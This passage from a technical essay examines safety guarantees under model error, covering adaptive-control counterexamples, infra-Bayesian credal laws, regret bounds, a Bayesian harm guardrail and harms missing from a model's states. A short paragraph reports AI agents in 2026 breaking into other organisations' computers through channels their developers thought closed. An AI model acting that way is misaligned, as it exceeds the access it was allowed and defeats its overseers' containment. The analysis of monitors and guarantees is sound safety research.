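Increasing $k$ widens the range of parameters that the model can tolerate, but from $k = 4$ upwards it also narrows the range that the real machine can tolerate. An engineer who responded to doubts about the model by widening the interval for $a$ and raising $k$ to cover it would make the machine less safe.

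The multiplicative-error test detects the problem. The relative error from the lags is $1/(1+0.2j\omega)^2 - 1$, which is close to zero for slow signals and peaks at 115% at about 7 radians per second. For $k = 4$, the product of this error and the closed-loop response never exceeds 0.87 for any $a$ between 0 and 1, so the loop passes. It would also pass with any other stable mechanism whose relative error is no larger at any frequency. For $k = 12$, the product peaks at 1.03 or more for every $a$ in that range, so the loop fails.

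### The Rohrs counterexample

Unlike the fixed-strength controller above, an *adaptive controller* changes its own settings while it runs, usually to make the plant behave like a chosen reference model. In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several such controllers would stabilise a plant whose parameters were not known in advance. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output.

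Charles Rohrs and his colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They presented the results at a conference in 1982, and the journal version followed as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer believes that the plant is $2/(s+1)$, but the true plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}.$$

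The second factor is heavily damped and about 15 times faster than the first, and it equals 1 for constant signals. The controller had to make the plant imitate the reference model $3/(s+3)$ while following the command

$$r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 \sin 16.1t.$$

The controller became unstable, but it did not become unstable with a slower command of similar size, $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$. At 16.1 radians per second, the true plant delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction pushes in the wrong direction. The controller would have been stable on the true plant if it had kept its initial settings, so adaptation caused the instability.

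Each setting changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by another signal in the loop. If the error and that signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, because $\sin^2 \omega t$ averages 1/2. The controller integrates this constant part, so the setting drifts without limit.

Disturbances at any frequency can also cause instability. When Rohrs and colleagues added the disturbance $0.5 \sin 8t$ to the output under a constant command, the output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually caused instability too. They found that halving a disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it, so a short test could easily miss the instability.

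The stability proofs were correct and covered a very wide range of parameter values, but only for plants with the assumed relative degree. The true plant's two extra stages of lag gave it a higher relative degree, so the proofs did not apply to it.

### Replies and repairs

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 paper accepts their use where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

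Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, argued in a reply printed by the journal that the trouble came from uninformative commands. A constant command gives enough information to determine only one setting, but this controller adjusts two, so the settings can drift along a line of equally good combinations. Åström recommended commands with enough variation at low frequencies. If engineers can't choose the commands, the controller can monitor how informative they are and add small test signals or stop adapting when they are not informative enough. Rohrs and colleagues conceded that this might help, but warned that the tolerable modelling error might still be extremely small. The command at 16.1 radians per second also varies enough to count as informative by the usual measure.

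Other researchers changed the controller. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) describe most of the replies from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or local. Their own fix, *projection*, keeps an adapted setting within a fixed limit. They proved that this keeps every signal bounded for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, whatever the command. For the Rohrs plant, the limit on feedback strength has to be below about 17.03, and they chose 16.7. In their simulation, the setting drifted for 1,377.5 seconds before reaching its limit, and the signals then stayed bounded, whereas they became unstable without the limit.

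The figure of 17.03 depends on the speed and damping of the missing dynamics. For the two actuator lags, Hussain and colleagues' formula gives the same upper limit on $k$ as the stability condition above. So although projection prevents the drift, the designer still needs to know something about the missing dynamics.

A newer design, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, stops adapting when the error is small. According to *Beyond Nonlinear Small-Gain Design* (2026), the design prevents drift however large the disturbance, and can succeed where the small-gain condition fails. It also works for some missing dynamics that no finite list of variables can describe. However, *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) calls the systems it covers a "special class" and leaves open how far the method extends.

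### Controllers that learn large systems

Chen and colleagues studied how much structural error a learning controller can tolerate as the system gets larger. In their model, the state $x_t$ has $d$ dimensions and follows

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + f_t.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown to the controller. The term $f_t$ is an outside disturbance, and $w_t$ is the model's structural error. This error may depend on past states in any way, as long as its total size up to any time is at most $h$ times that of the state.

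If a controller has to learn $A$ and $B$, the small-gain theorem permits only an $h$ that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Chen and colleagues designed a controller that tolerates $h$ up to $1/(12\sqrt{d})$, which is about 0.8% for a system with 100 dimensions. The controller requires an independent control for every dimension of the state and learns by applying large inputs. The guaranteed bound on how much the system amplifies disturbances grows exponentially with $d$. This bound proves that the state remains finite, but the state may still reach dangerous values.

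Replacing a simple model with a neural network doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the model's remaining error is below a threshold. A larger network may reduce this error but may also lower the threshold, and which effect is larger is an open question. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, notes that accurate predictions alone don't make a learned controller stable.

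### Where the gain bound comes from

These theorems protect against structural error, including hidden variables and missing links, but only if the error acts through inputs and outputs that the model already contains and its gain has a known limit. The small-gain theorem also requires the error to be stable on its own. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the loop is stable, so a separate argument has to show that a stable loop is safe.

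The gain limit is an input to the theorem, so engineers have to find it separately. They can send sine waves of many frequencies through an actuator and measure the response, or work out from physics how fast a motor can turn. In *Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson teaches how to derive an error bound either from ranges for the parameters or from the measured frequency responses of several plants. A bound derived from parameter ranges can still miss a mechanism that the formula lacks, while one derived from measurements can include unknown mechanisms, provided that they were active during the measurements and that the plant in use resembles those tested.

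### A gain bound for an AI system

An AI system that balances an electricity grid could meet these conditions. It sends power settings to generators and receives measurements of voltage and frequency, so engineers can estimate how far the grid's response differs from the model. If the system can also send messages to the grid's staff, it can affect the grid in a way that those measurements don't cover.

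In an open environment, it is hard even to define the gain. An actuator command has a size in volts or newtons, but a line of computer code has no comparable measure, and changing one character may do nothing or delete a database. The agent that screens genetic sequences can only accept or reject them, and one wrong acceptance could start an epidemic, in which each case causes more cases. The missing dynamics would then be unstable in themselves, so the small-gain theorem wouldn't apply.

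Developers could limit an AI system's actions instead, with caps on spending, slower network access or physical isolation. These measures limit the signals that go into the environment, but not how strongly the environment responds. They also work only if the developers know every channel the system can act through. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 used connections that their developers believed were closed.

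The nearest substitute for a gain bound may be a limit on how far the true probabilities of each action's outcomes can differ from the model's. This limit applies to code and messages as well as to voltages, but it is much harder to measure. An engineer can test an actuator across its whole frequency range in an afternoon, but no comparable test covers every message an AI system might send and every way people might respond.

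## Whether credal world models can represent structural error

Limiting how far the true probabilities can differ from the model's is one way to build a credal set. Some AI safety researchers think credal sets can do more, and support valid guarantees about worlds whose structure nobody has fully worked out. The most developed version of this idea is *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making due mainly to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. The argument has four premises:

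1. The real world is too complex to be among the hypotheses that anyone can write down and compute with.
2. A hypothesis need not be a single distribution. It can be a credal set that fixes some probabilities and leaves others open.
3. Such a set can contain the truth even if no precise model on the modeller's list matches it.
4. The worst case over a set that contains the truth is a valid bound on what really happens.

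If all four premises hold, a modeller can give a valid guarantee without a correct model of everything. The second premise is a definition and the fourth is the mathematical conditional behind every robust guarantee, so only the first and third need defending.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defends the first premise by arguing that any family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) adds a reason that concerns other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, in which case Alice and Bob can't both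 play such a strategy and both be right about each other. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems is in the same position.

### A half-predictable sequence

The example for the third premise is a machine that prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Each even-numbered entry is 0 with probability 0.9, whatever came before. The odd-numbered entries come from a process that is too complicated for the modeller to describe and may even react to the modeller's behaviour. Before each entry, a player can guess it or pass. A right guess wins 1 unit and a wrong one loses 1.

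The modeller's hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences in which each even entry is 0 with probability 0.9, given everything before it. This set is convex because it is defined by linear conditions, namely $P(h0) = 0.9\,P(h)$ for every opening $h$ that ends just before an even entry. It contains the true distribution however the odd entries are generated. In the worst case every guess at an odd entry is wrong, so the player passes on odd entries and guesses 0 on even ones. This guarantees an average win of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units for each pair of entries.

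A Bayesian with precise models can do much worse. Suppose the analyst has two:

- Model A gives each even entry a 0.9 probability of being 0, which is correct, and each odd entry a 0.9 probability of being 0.
- Model B treats every entry as a fair coin toss.

If half of the odd entries turn out to be 1, model B fits better overall. After 1,000 pairs, the odds in its favour will almost always exceed $10^{20}$ to one. Model A's mistake about the odd entries therefore leads the analyst to stop guessing the even entries, although model A was right about them.

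The Bayesian could add a third model that predicts the even entries correctly and treats each odd entry as a fair coin flip, and would then win as much as the cautious player. But if a bet on an odd entry wins 1.1 units for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, the Bayesian expects to gain 0.05 units and accepts. If the process reacts to the player's habits, the Bayesian may lose every such bet.

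### Infra-Bayesian laws

The player in the sequence example only watches, but an AI system also acts, so a hypothesis must describe what happens under each policy. Infra-Bayesian theory does this in four steps.

A complete history is an endless sequence of actions and observations. An *environment* $e$ specifies the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $e$ together determine one probability distribution over complete histories, $P_e^\pi$.

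Next, the modeller chooses a set $E$ of environments. The corresponding *law* $\Lambda$ is the function that takes a policy and returns a credal set of histories:

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \text{the closed convex hull of } \{P_e^\pi : e \in E\}.$$

The convex hull adds all mixtures of these distributions. An ordinary model is the special case in which $E$ has one member.

The third step is the decision rule. If $L$ is the loss attached to a history, the agent picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss:

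$$\min_\pi \; \max_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_P[L].$$

This is the *minimax* rule. If the true environment belongs to $E$, the true expected loss of any policy $\pi$ is at most the inner maximum.

Finally, learning requires a measure of success, because nobody knows in advance which law holds. The *regret* of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could guarantee under the same law:

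$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda) = \max_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_P[L] \;-\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{P \in \Lambda(\pi')} E_P[L].$$

A class of laws is *learnable* if there are policies whose average regret approaches zero for every law in the class as their planning horizon grows. The agent can also put a prior probability on each law and minimise its average regret under that prior.

Laws suit causal errors because they treat each policy separately. For the valve with the unrecorded fault, a law could give the logged harm rate of 1.22% if the operators stay in charge. If the valve is opened in every shift, it could give Manski's range of 1.22% to 28.22%, so an agent concerned only with harm would leave the operators in charge.

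The earlier sets that covered a missing variable or an unmodelled mechanism can also be written as laws. For the two cooling pumps, a law can fix how often each pump fails and leave open how the failures are related. World models as Dalrymple and colleagues define them can express all these examples too. However, no law can include an outcome that the modeller has no name for.

### Learning with credal hypotheses

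The first detailed results concern *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called "arms", and sees the outcome. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has one fixed, unknown distribution of outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed, unknown credal set instead. Each round, an adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

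One of the thesis's examples is a city with three roads. The first runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and the second from the neighbourhood to the cinema. The third road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. An algorithm sets the lights every day. It assumes that the average traffic on the third road and the average total leaving the neighbourhood are constant but unknown. It makes no assumption about how people split between the beach and the cinema, since that may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the two constants without modelling any of these influences.

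Kosoy's main theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome, not the rest of the distribution.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average 0.4".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too sharply with it.
- The hypotheses form a family with a fixed number of unknown parameters, which enter the equations linearly.

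Under these assumptions, Kosoy's algorithm has a regret after $N$ rounds of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the parameter space, $D_W$ the number of independent equations and $C$ the range of the reward. $R$ measures how badly scaled the problem is. $S$ is the sine of an angle, and it is small when the solutions of the equations barely graze the set of possible outcomes. Since total regret grows like $\sqrt N$, average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

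The restriction to equations matters for safety because safety claims are usually inequalities, such as "the valve jams in at most a quarter of shifts". Kosoy proved that for some families of hypotheses very close to inequalities, regret over $N$ rounds must grow at least like $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions the exponent is about 0.98, so halving this lower bound on average regret would take about 800 trillion times as many rounds. The example has infinitely many arms, so it does not rule out learning inequalities when there are only a few.

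Appel and Kosoy's paper covers a much broader class of problems, including robust Markov decision processes in which the agent plays many episodes of fixed length. Their hypotheses can include inequalities. With $S$ states ($S$ here is not the sine), $A$ actions, $H$ steps in an episode and $T$ episodes, regret is at most $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3 A T})$, under a condition on the scale of the rewards. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. For bandits of Kosoy's kind, they reduced the regret bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

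These bounds are large in practice. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound on regret per episode falls below 0.01 only after about 5 billion episodes, even ignoring the hidden factors. Appel and Kosoy also do not provide an efficient way to compute what their algorithm should do.

Bayes' rule can't score a credal hypothesis directly, because such a hypothesis gives the data a range of probabilities instead of one. For finite lists of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy replace it with a kind of prediction market. The algorithm publishes a forecast for each action, and each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor. When a forecast falls outside a hypothesis's credal set, that bettor bets against it. If the hypothesis is true, such bets make money on average. But the algorithm chooses its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means that no bettor can keep profiting.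 The forecasts therefore can't stay far outside a true hypothesis's set for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error over all rounds is at most 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. (The error in any one round is at most 1.)

A forecast within the set can still mislead the agent. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action always earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but overstates the reward. The market therefore includes another bettor who profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic.

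### Efficient learning and its limits

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learning algorithm for a case in which the possible arms form a ball and so do the possible outcomes. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the expected outcome, and the solution set must not be nearly tangent to the ball. The algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

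The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and expected outcome it treats as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst-case reward, adding a penalty for outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them. It repeats that arm until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement is substantial, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

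Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A simplex is the natural way to describe a valve that either jams, bursts or works. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then can't, in general, find the best arm efficiently. The problem becomes easy again if there are only a few arms, because standard adversarial bandit algorithms then apply.

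The paper dates from October 2026 and deserves independent checking. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix and GPT-6 Astra improved their regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$.

### The worst-case benchmark

All three works measure regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is the most value an agent who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. This can be much less than the best value achievable in the true world.

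For the city, suppose each crossing has a 100-second cycle and every light lasts at least 10 seconds. Average traffic, on the thesis's scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4 from the neighbourhood and 0.2 on the third road. If every light is red for 50 seconds, a driver meets a red light half the time and then waits 25 seconds on average. The expected wait is 12.5 seconds per crossing. Drivers from the neighbourhood pass one crossing and drivers on the third road pass two, so the total is

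$$0.4 \times 12.5 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 12.5 = 10,$$

however people divide themselves between beach and cinema. No other setting guarantees a lower total.

But if everyone always goes to the beach, the city could cut the total to 6.8 by shortening the red light on the beach road to 33 seconds and giving the third road 90 seconds of green at the cinema crossing. An algorithm that left the lights alone would still have zero regret under the original hypothesis.

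Kosoy acknowledges that this is a "weaker notion of regret" than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy have good reason to accept it, because an earlier theorem shows that in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

The benchmark also improves when the class contains a more specific true hypothesis. If "everyone goes to the beach" is in the class, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must approach 6.8. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that the learner's average reward will be comparable to or higher than the best of their worst-case values.

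A worst-case benchmark is appropriate for a safety guarantee. A greater difficulty is that regret is a total over many rounds. If each disaster adds 1 unit of regret, a regret of $\sqrt T$ over a million rounds allows 1,000 disasters. The bandit results also assume that the agent can always play another round, and the episodic results assume that every episode starts afresh. An agent that might cause irreversible harm while learning needs a separate guarantee for that period. One option is to restrict it to actions that are acceptable under every law not yet ruled out.

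### Bayesian mixtures over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps precise theories but treats them cautiously. It estimates the risk of each action an AI system is about to take and blocks those that are too risky. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. Relying on whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but would give implausible theories as much influence as plausible ones.

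Their solution weights each prediction of harm by the theory's posterior probability. Let $D$ be the data, $x$ the situation and proposed action, and $H = 1$ the event of harm. The guardrail uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises

$$P(\tau \mid D)\; P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 0.95 and gives a risk of 0.01, while theory B has a posterior of 0.05 and gives a risk of 0.5. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its risk gives 0.0095 for A and 0.025 for B. The guardrail selects the theory with the larger product, so it uses B's estimate of 0.5. The posterior-weighted average of the two estimates would be 0.0345.

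Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a number of observations after which the true theory $\tau^*$ always satisfies

$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H = 1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

This version requires independent observations from one fixed distribution and a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. The true theory's posterior then eventually exceeds every other theory's. From that point on, another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm, so the estimate can't be too low. There are also bounds for data that are not independent, but they hold only with a certain probability and still require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

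The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. If B is true but its posterior has fallen to 0.01 by bad luck, the products are 0.0099 for A and 0.005 for B, and the guardrail reports a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.5.

When the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the closest theories available, as Bengio and colleagues note. The bound then applies to the harm those theories predict, which may be less than the real harm. Suppose every theory of the cooling pumps treats their failures as independent, and the engineers have unlimited records of the pumps' joint behavior. The closest theory gives each pump its true failure rate of 0.0198, so the guardrail calculates the probability of a double failure as 0.0198² ≈ 0.0004. The true probability is 0.0051, which is 13 times as high.

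A law that leaves the relation between the pumps open gives a bound of 0.0198, which is valid but almost four times the true value. A Bayesian who included the oil tank, or who allowed every joint distribution over the two pumps, would learn the true value. With many components, however, allowing every joint distribution requires far more data than anyone has.

### Whether some law contains the truth

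Appel and Kosoy write that in their framework the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic". This is a fair description, because an infra-Bayesian only needs one of the laws to contain the truth, whereas an ordinary Bayesian needs one of the precise models to be true. But it is still an assumption, and Kosoy and Pathak state explicitly that the learner's known class must include a true hypothesis.

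In the sequence example, suppose that after a year the probability that an even entry is 0 drops from 0.9 to 0.4. The law no longer contains the truth, and a player who keeps guessing 0 loses 0.2 units per pair instead of winning 0.8. The guarantee would have held under any change in the odd entries, but the law allowed for no change in the even ones.

In reply to this kind of objection, Kosoy has said that the true world lies outside the class, but that the class probably contains "a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth", meaning a less specific description that the truth still satisfies. Kosoy sketches how to build such a class. The modeller starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too large to compute with, and replaces each hypothesis with a manageable law that contains it. One of these laws is certain to contain the true world if that world has positive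 probability under the original prior.

This makes the assumption much easier to believe, since the starting list can be enormous and could include, for instance, every world that a computer program could simulate. Bengio and colleagues' theorem also allows such a list, because there are only countably many programs, but no real system could compute the posterior. The infra-Bayesian only has to compute with the coarser laws. However, the recipe doesn't ensure that those laws are specific enough to be useful, and it requires someone to find a manageable law that provably contains a hypothesis too complex to analyse fully.

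The word "non-trivial" is essential in Kosoy's reply. The law that contains every environment is always true for the actions and observations the modeller has listed, but it supports only guarantees that follow from the policy itself, such as that a player who never bets never loses a bet.

A set of probabilities this wide can also prevent learning. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against the view that someone with no relevant evidence should spread their credence over the whole interval from 0 to 1, partly because this rules out learning from experience in certain cases. For example, the set of all possible priors over a coin's unknown bias includes one that assigns probability 1 to the coin having a 0.001 chance of landing heads. After 1,000 heads in a row, that prior still gives the next head a probability of 0.001, so the lower probability of heads is still at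 most 0.001.

Infra-Bayesians can answer that their agent need not rely on the widest law alone. A class can contain that law alongside many narrower ones, and an agent with low regret on all of them does nearly as well as the most favourable true law permits. Including the widest law therefore does no harm, but the agent benefits only if a narrower law is also true.

### Choosing what to leave open

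The formalism does not determine how wide a law has to be. In the pump example, the rectangular set that excluded the true world and the set of separate failure rates that included it are both legitimate credal hypotheses. To choose correctly between them, the modeller has to suspect that the pumps might have something in common.

A learning agent can discover some of these mistakes. Kosoy and Pathak observe that their learner may never find out everything the true hypothesis permits, because the adversary may use only some of its options. They consider this harmless, since the learner does not need to know about options the adversary never uses. If the adversary starts using a new option, the learner enlarges its ellipsoid, and this can't happen often.

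This reasoning is sound for average performance but less reassuring for safety, because a single surprise may be catastrophic. The pumps might fail separately for years before the first shift with contaminated oil. An agent that had concluded the pumps fail independently would learn of the common cause only from a double failure, which might destroy the plant.

Defenders can also point out that the alternatives have similar or worse problems. Some methods allow for a gap between model and world by adding an error term to the regret bound. Appel and Kosoy object that these methods usually need the model to be approximately right everywhere, while real approximations often fail outside a particular region. A credal set can be narrow where the modeller has good evidence and wide elsewhere. Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment and compares the agent only with a given class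 of strategies, but in reinforcement learning it usually needs an impractical amount of data. On this comparison, credal sets are an improvement over precise models, even if they come with no proof that they are wide enough.

The case for credal world models is probably strongest where the modeller can identify the source of the uncertainty but cannot predict it. Human behaviour is the main example. Dalrymple and colleagues represent it with sets of possible behaviours, a form of *nondeterminism* that attaches no probabilities to what people might do. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the behaviour of the people around it needs a set of distributions and may depend on what the robot did earlier. The modeller does not have to explain why people act as they do, so the model can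 be wrong about their motives without invalidating the guarantee.

The modeller still has to decide which human behaviours the model allows. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake on a dry road, even with instant reactions. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out closer than that at any moment, no policy that drives past pedestrians at 50 km/h can be guaranteed to avoid hitting one. To get a guarantee for normal driving, the modeller therefore has to exclude some things that pedestrians are physically able to do, assuming that they rarely or never do them. That assumption may stop being true once people learn that the cars always try to stop.

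## Outcomes missing from the state space

A model that lets pedestrians step out at any moment may be too cautious to be useful, but it has a state for a pedestrian in the road. If a model has no state for a harm, caution about the model's probabilities won't cover that harm. Every uncertainty set discussed so far, including infra-Bayesian laws, consists of distributions over situations or observations that somebody listed in advance, so widening the set does not add any that were left out.

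Suppose a chemical plant's world model tracks only the temperature at the outlet, in three bands: cool, warm and hot. The specification allows at most 1% of shifts to be hot. The engineers don't know that the reaction can also produce a toxin, which leaves through the outlet and reaches a river downstream. It escapes in none of the cool shifts, 10% of the warm ones and half of the hot ones. The engineers can choose between two controllers:

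| Controller | Cool | Warm | Hot | Shifts with a toxic release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 29% | 1% | 3.4% |
| B | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Both controllers meet the specification, and B has a tenth as many hot shifts as A. But B avoids the hot band by running warm most of the time, which more than doubles the number of toxic releases. The model may still forecast temperature perfectly for both.

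### Harm that the model cannot express

The true state is a pair $(s, z)$, where $s$ is the temperature band and $z$ is whether the toxin escapes. The model contains only $s$, so the only harms it can represent are sets of bands, such as "hot". A toxic release is not a set of bands, because one warm shift may have a release and another may not. The harm is therefore not *measurable* with respect to $s$, meaning that knowing $s$ does not settle whether the harm happened.

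Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of band $s$, and $h(s)$ the share of shifts in that band in which the toxin escapes. The probability of harm is then

$$P(H) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, h(s).$$

An uncertainty set over $s$ can restrict $\mu$, but not $h$. If nothing restricts $h$, then $P(H)$ can be anything from 0 to 1, even for an engineer who knows $\mu$ exactly. Even the set of all distributions over $s$, which must contain the true $\mu$, gives no bound on toxic releases. The contaminated oil in the two-pump example was a milder problem because the model left out the oil but had a state for both pumps failing, so a wide enough set could cover the oil's effect.

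A useful bound therefore needs an added assumption about $h$. Suppose a chemist can show that the toxin never forms in cool shifts and escapes in at most a fifth of warm ones, but knows nothing about hot ones. Then

$$P(H) \le 0.2\,\mu(\text{warm}) + \mu(\text{hot}),$$

which is 0.068 for controller A and 0.161 for controller B. Both bounds are valid, and they rank the controllers correctly. But the chemist had to know about the toxin to state the assumption. The limit of a fifth must also hold under every controller. If a new one slows the flow to save energy, the toxin may have more time to form at the same temperature, and $h$ could rise without any change in $\mu$.

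### A state for "anything else"

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all state for unlisted outcomes and count it as harmful. If the verifier proves that the listed harms have probability at most $\delta$, and the catch-all has probability at most $\varepsilon$, the total risk is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. Without a limit on the catch-all's probability, the bound on total risk is 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a model that may fail over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $n$ is one million, this bound is about 37%. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely small $\varepsilon$, and no calculation inside the model can show that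 $\varepsilon$ is that small.

Records sometimes allow an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, puts this probability at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If four kinds of fault have each occurred once in 2,000 shifts, the estimate is 0.002. The method assumes that future shifts resemble past ones, which may not be true with a new AI controller. It also assumes that people notice when something new happens.

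That second assumption fails for the toxin. A burst valve fits neither "jam" nor "no jam", so an operator would log it under "anything else". But a warm shift with a toxic release still fits "warm", so the operator would not use the catch-all. Catch-all states can cover a missing alternative, such as the burst, but not a missing dimension, such as the toxin. Even for missing alternatives, the decision-maker can compare policies only by guessing a separate $\varepsilon$ for each policy.

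### Belief in none of the listed outcomes

Probability theory divides a total of 1 among the listed outcomes. *Belief functions* divide it among sets of outcomes, so evidence can support "A or B" without favouring either. In 1990 Philippe Smets described a version, the *transferable belief model*, that also allows weight on the empty set. Smets called this the open-world assumption. Weight on the empty set can mean that the true outcome is not listed.

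An example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrates Smets's rule. One doctor gives illness A a weight of 0.95 and illness B 0.05. Another gives illness C 0.95 and B 0.05. The rule multiplies each weight from the first doctor by each from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two diagnoses have in common. B is the only diagnosis the doctors share, and it gets 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The other pairs have nothing in common, so the remaining 0.9975 goes to the empty set. Arthur Dempster's older rule discards the empty set's weight and rescales the rest to 1, which makes B certain even though both doctors think it unlikely.

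The weight of 0.9975 on the empty set is a useful warning, but Smets's method removes it when someone has to make a decision. The method converts the weights into ordinary probabilities by dividing them by 1 minus the weight on the empty set, which makes B certain again. A user could check the weight on the empty set first and refuse to decide, but would need a separate rule for when to do so.

The warning also depends on disagreement between sources. Two thermometers that both read "warm" agree completely, so combining them puts no weight on the empty set, whether or not the toxin is escaping. A modeller can assign some weight to the empty set by hand, but that weight is the same kind of guess as $\varepsilon$.

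### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage considered when an incomplete model is good enough for making decisions. He called such a model a *small world*. Each of its states stands for many states of a *grand world*, which leaves out nothing that matters. A definite outcome in the small world, such as a warm shift, is an uncertain prospect in the grand world, since the toxin may or may not escape.

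For the plant, the small world is faithful if each band has a fixed expected loss, whichever controller produced it and whatever happened earlier. If a toxic release causes a loss of 100 units, the engineers could assign a loss of 0 to cool shifts, 10 to warm ones and 50 to hot ones. They would then choose controller A, with an expected loss of 3.4 against 8.0, without a state for the toxin. When they later discovered the toxin, they could split "warm" into "warm with a release" and "warm without", and their earlier calculations would still be correct.

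If one controller slows the flow, its warm shifts are worse than the other's, so no single number fits the band. The engineers can always compute an expected loss in the small world, but they can't check whether it is correct without looking at the grand world. Savage admitted that he could not fully explain how people arrive at their small worlds or justify them.

### Growing awareness

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory in 2013 of how someone should change their beliefs after discovering an outcome they had never considered. In their framework, a state specifies the outcome of every available action. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third outcome that either action could produce raises the number to $3^2 = 9$.

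Their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the relative probabilities of the old states the same when new states are added. Suppose an operator thinks that a valve will jam with probability 0.1 and work with probability 0.9, then learns that it can also burst and gives this a probability of 0.01. The probabilities of jamming and working become 0.099 and 0.891, so working is still nine times as likely as jamming. The rule doesn't determine the probability of bursting.

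Keeping the old ratios is also sometimes a mistake. An engineer who learns that two pumps share an oil tank should raise the probability of both failing relative to that of only one failing. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised the rule on similar grounds, arguing that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities.

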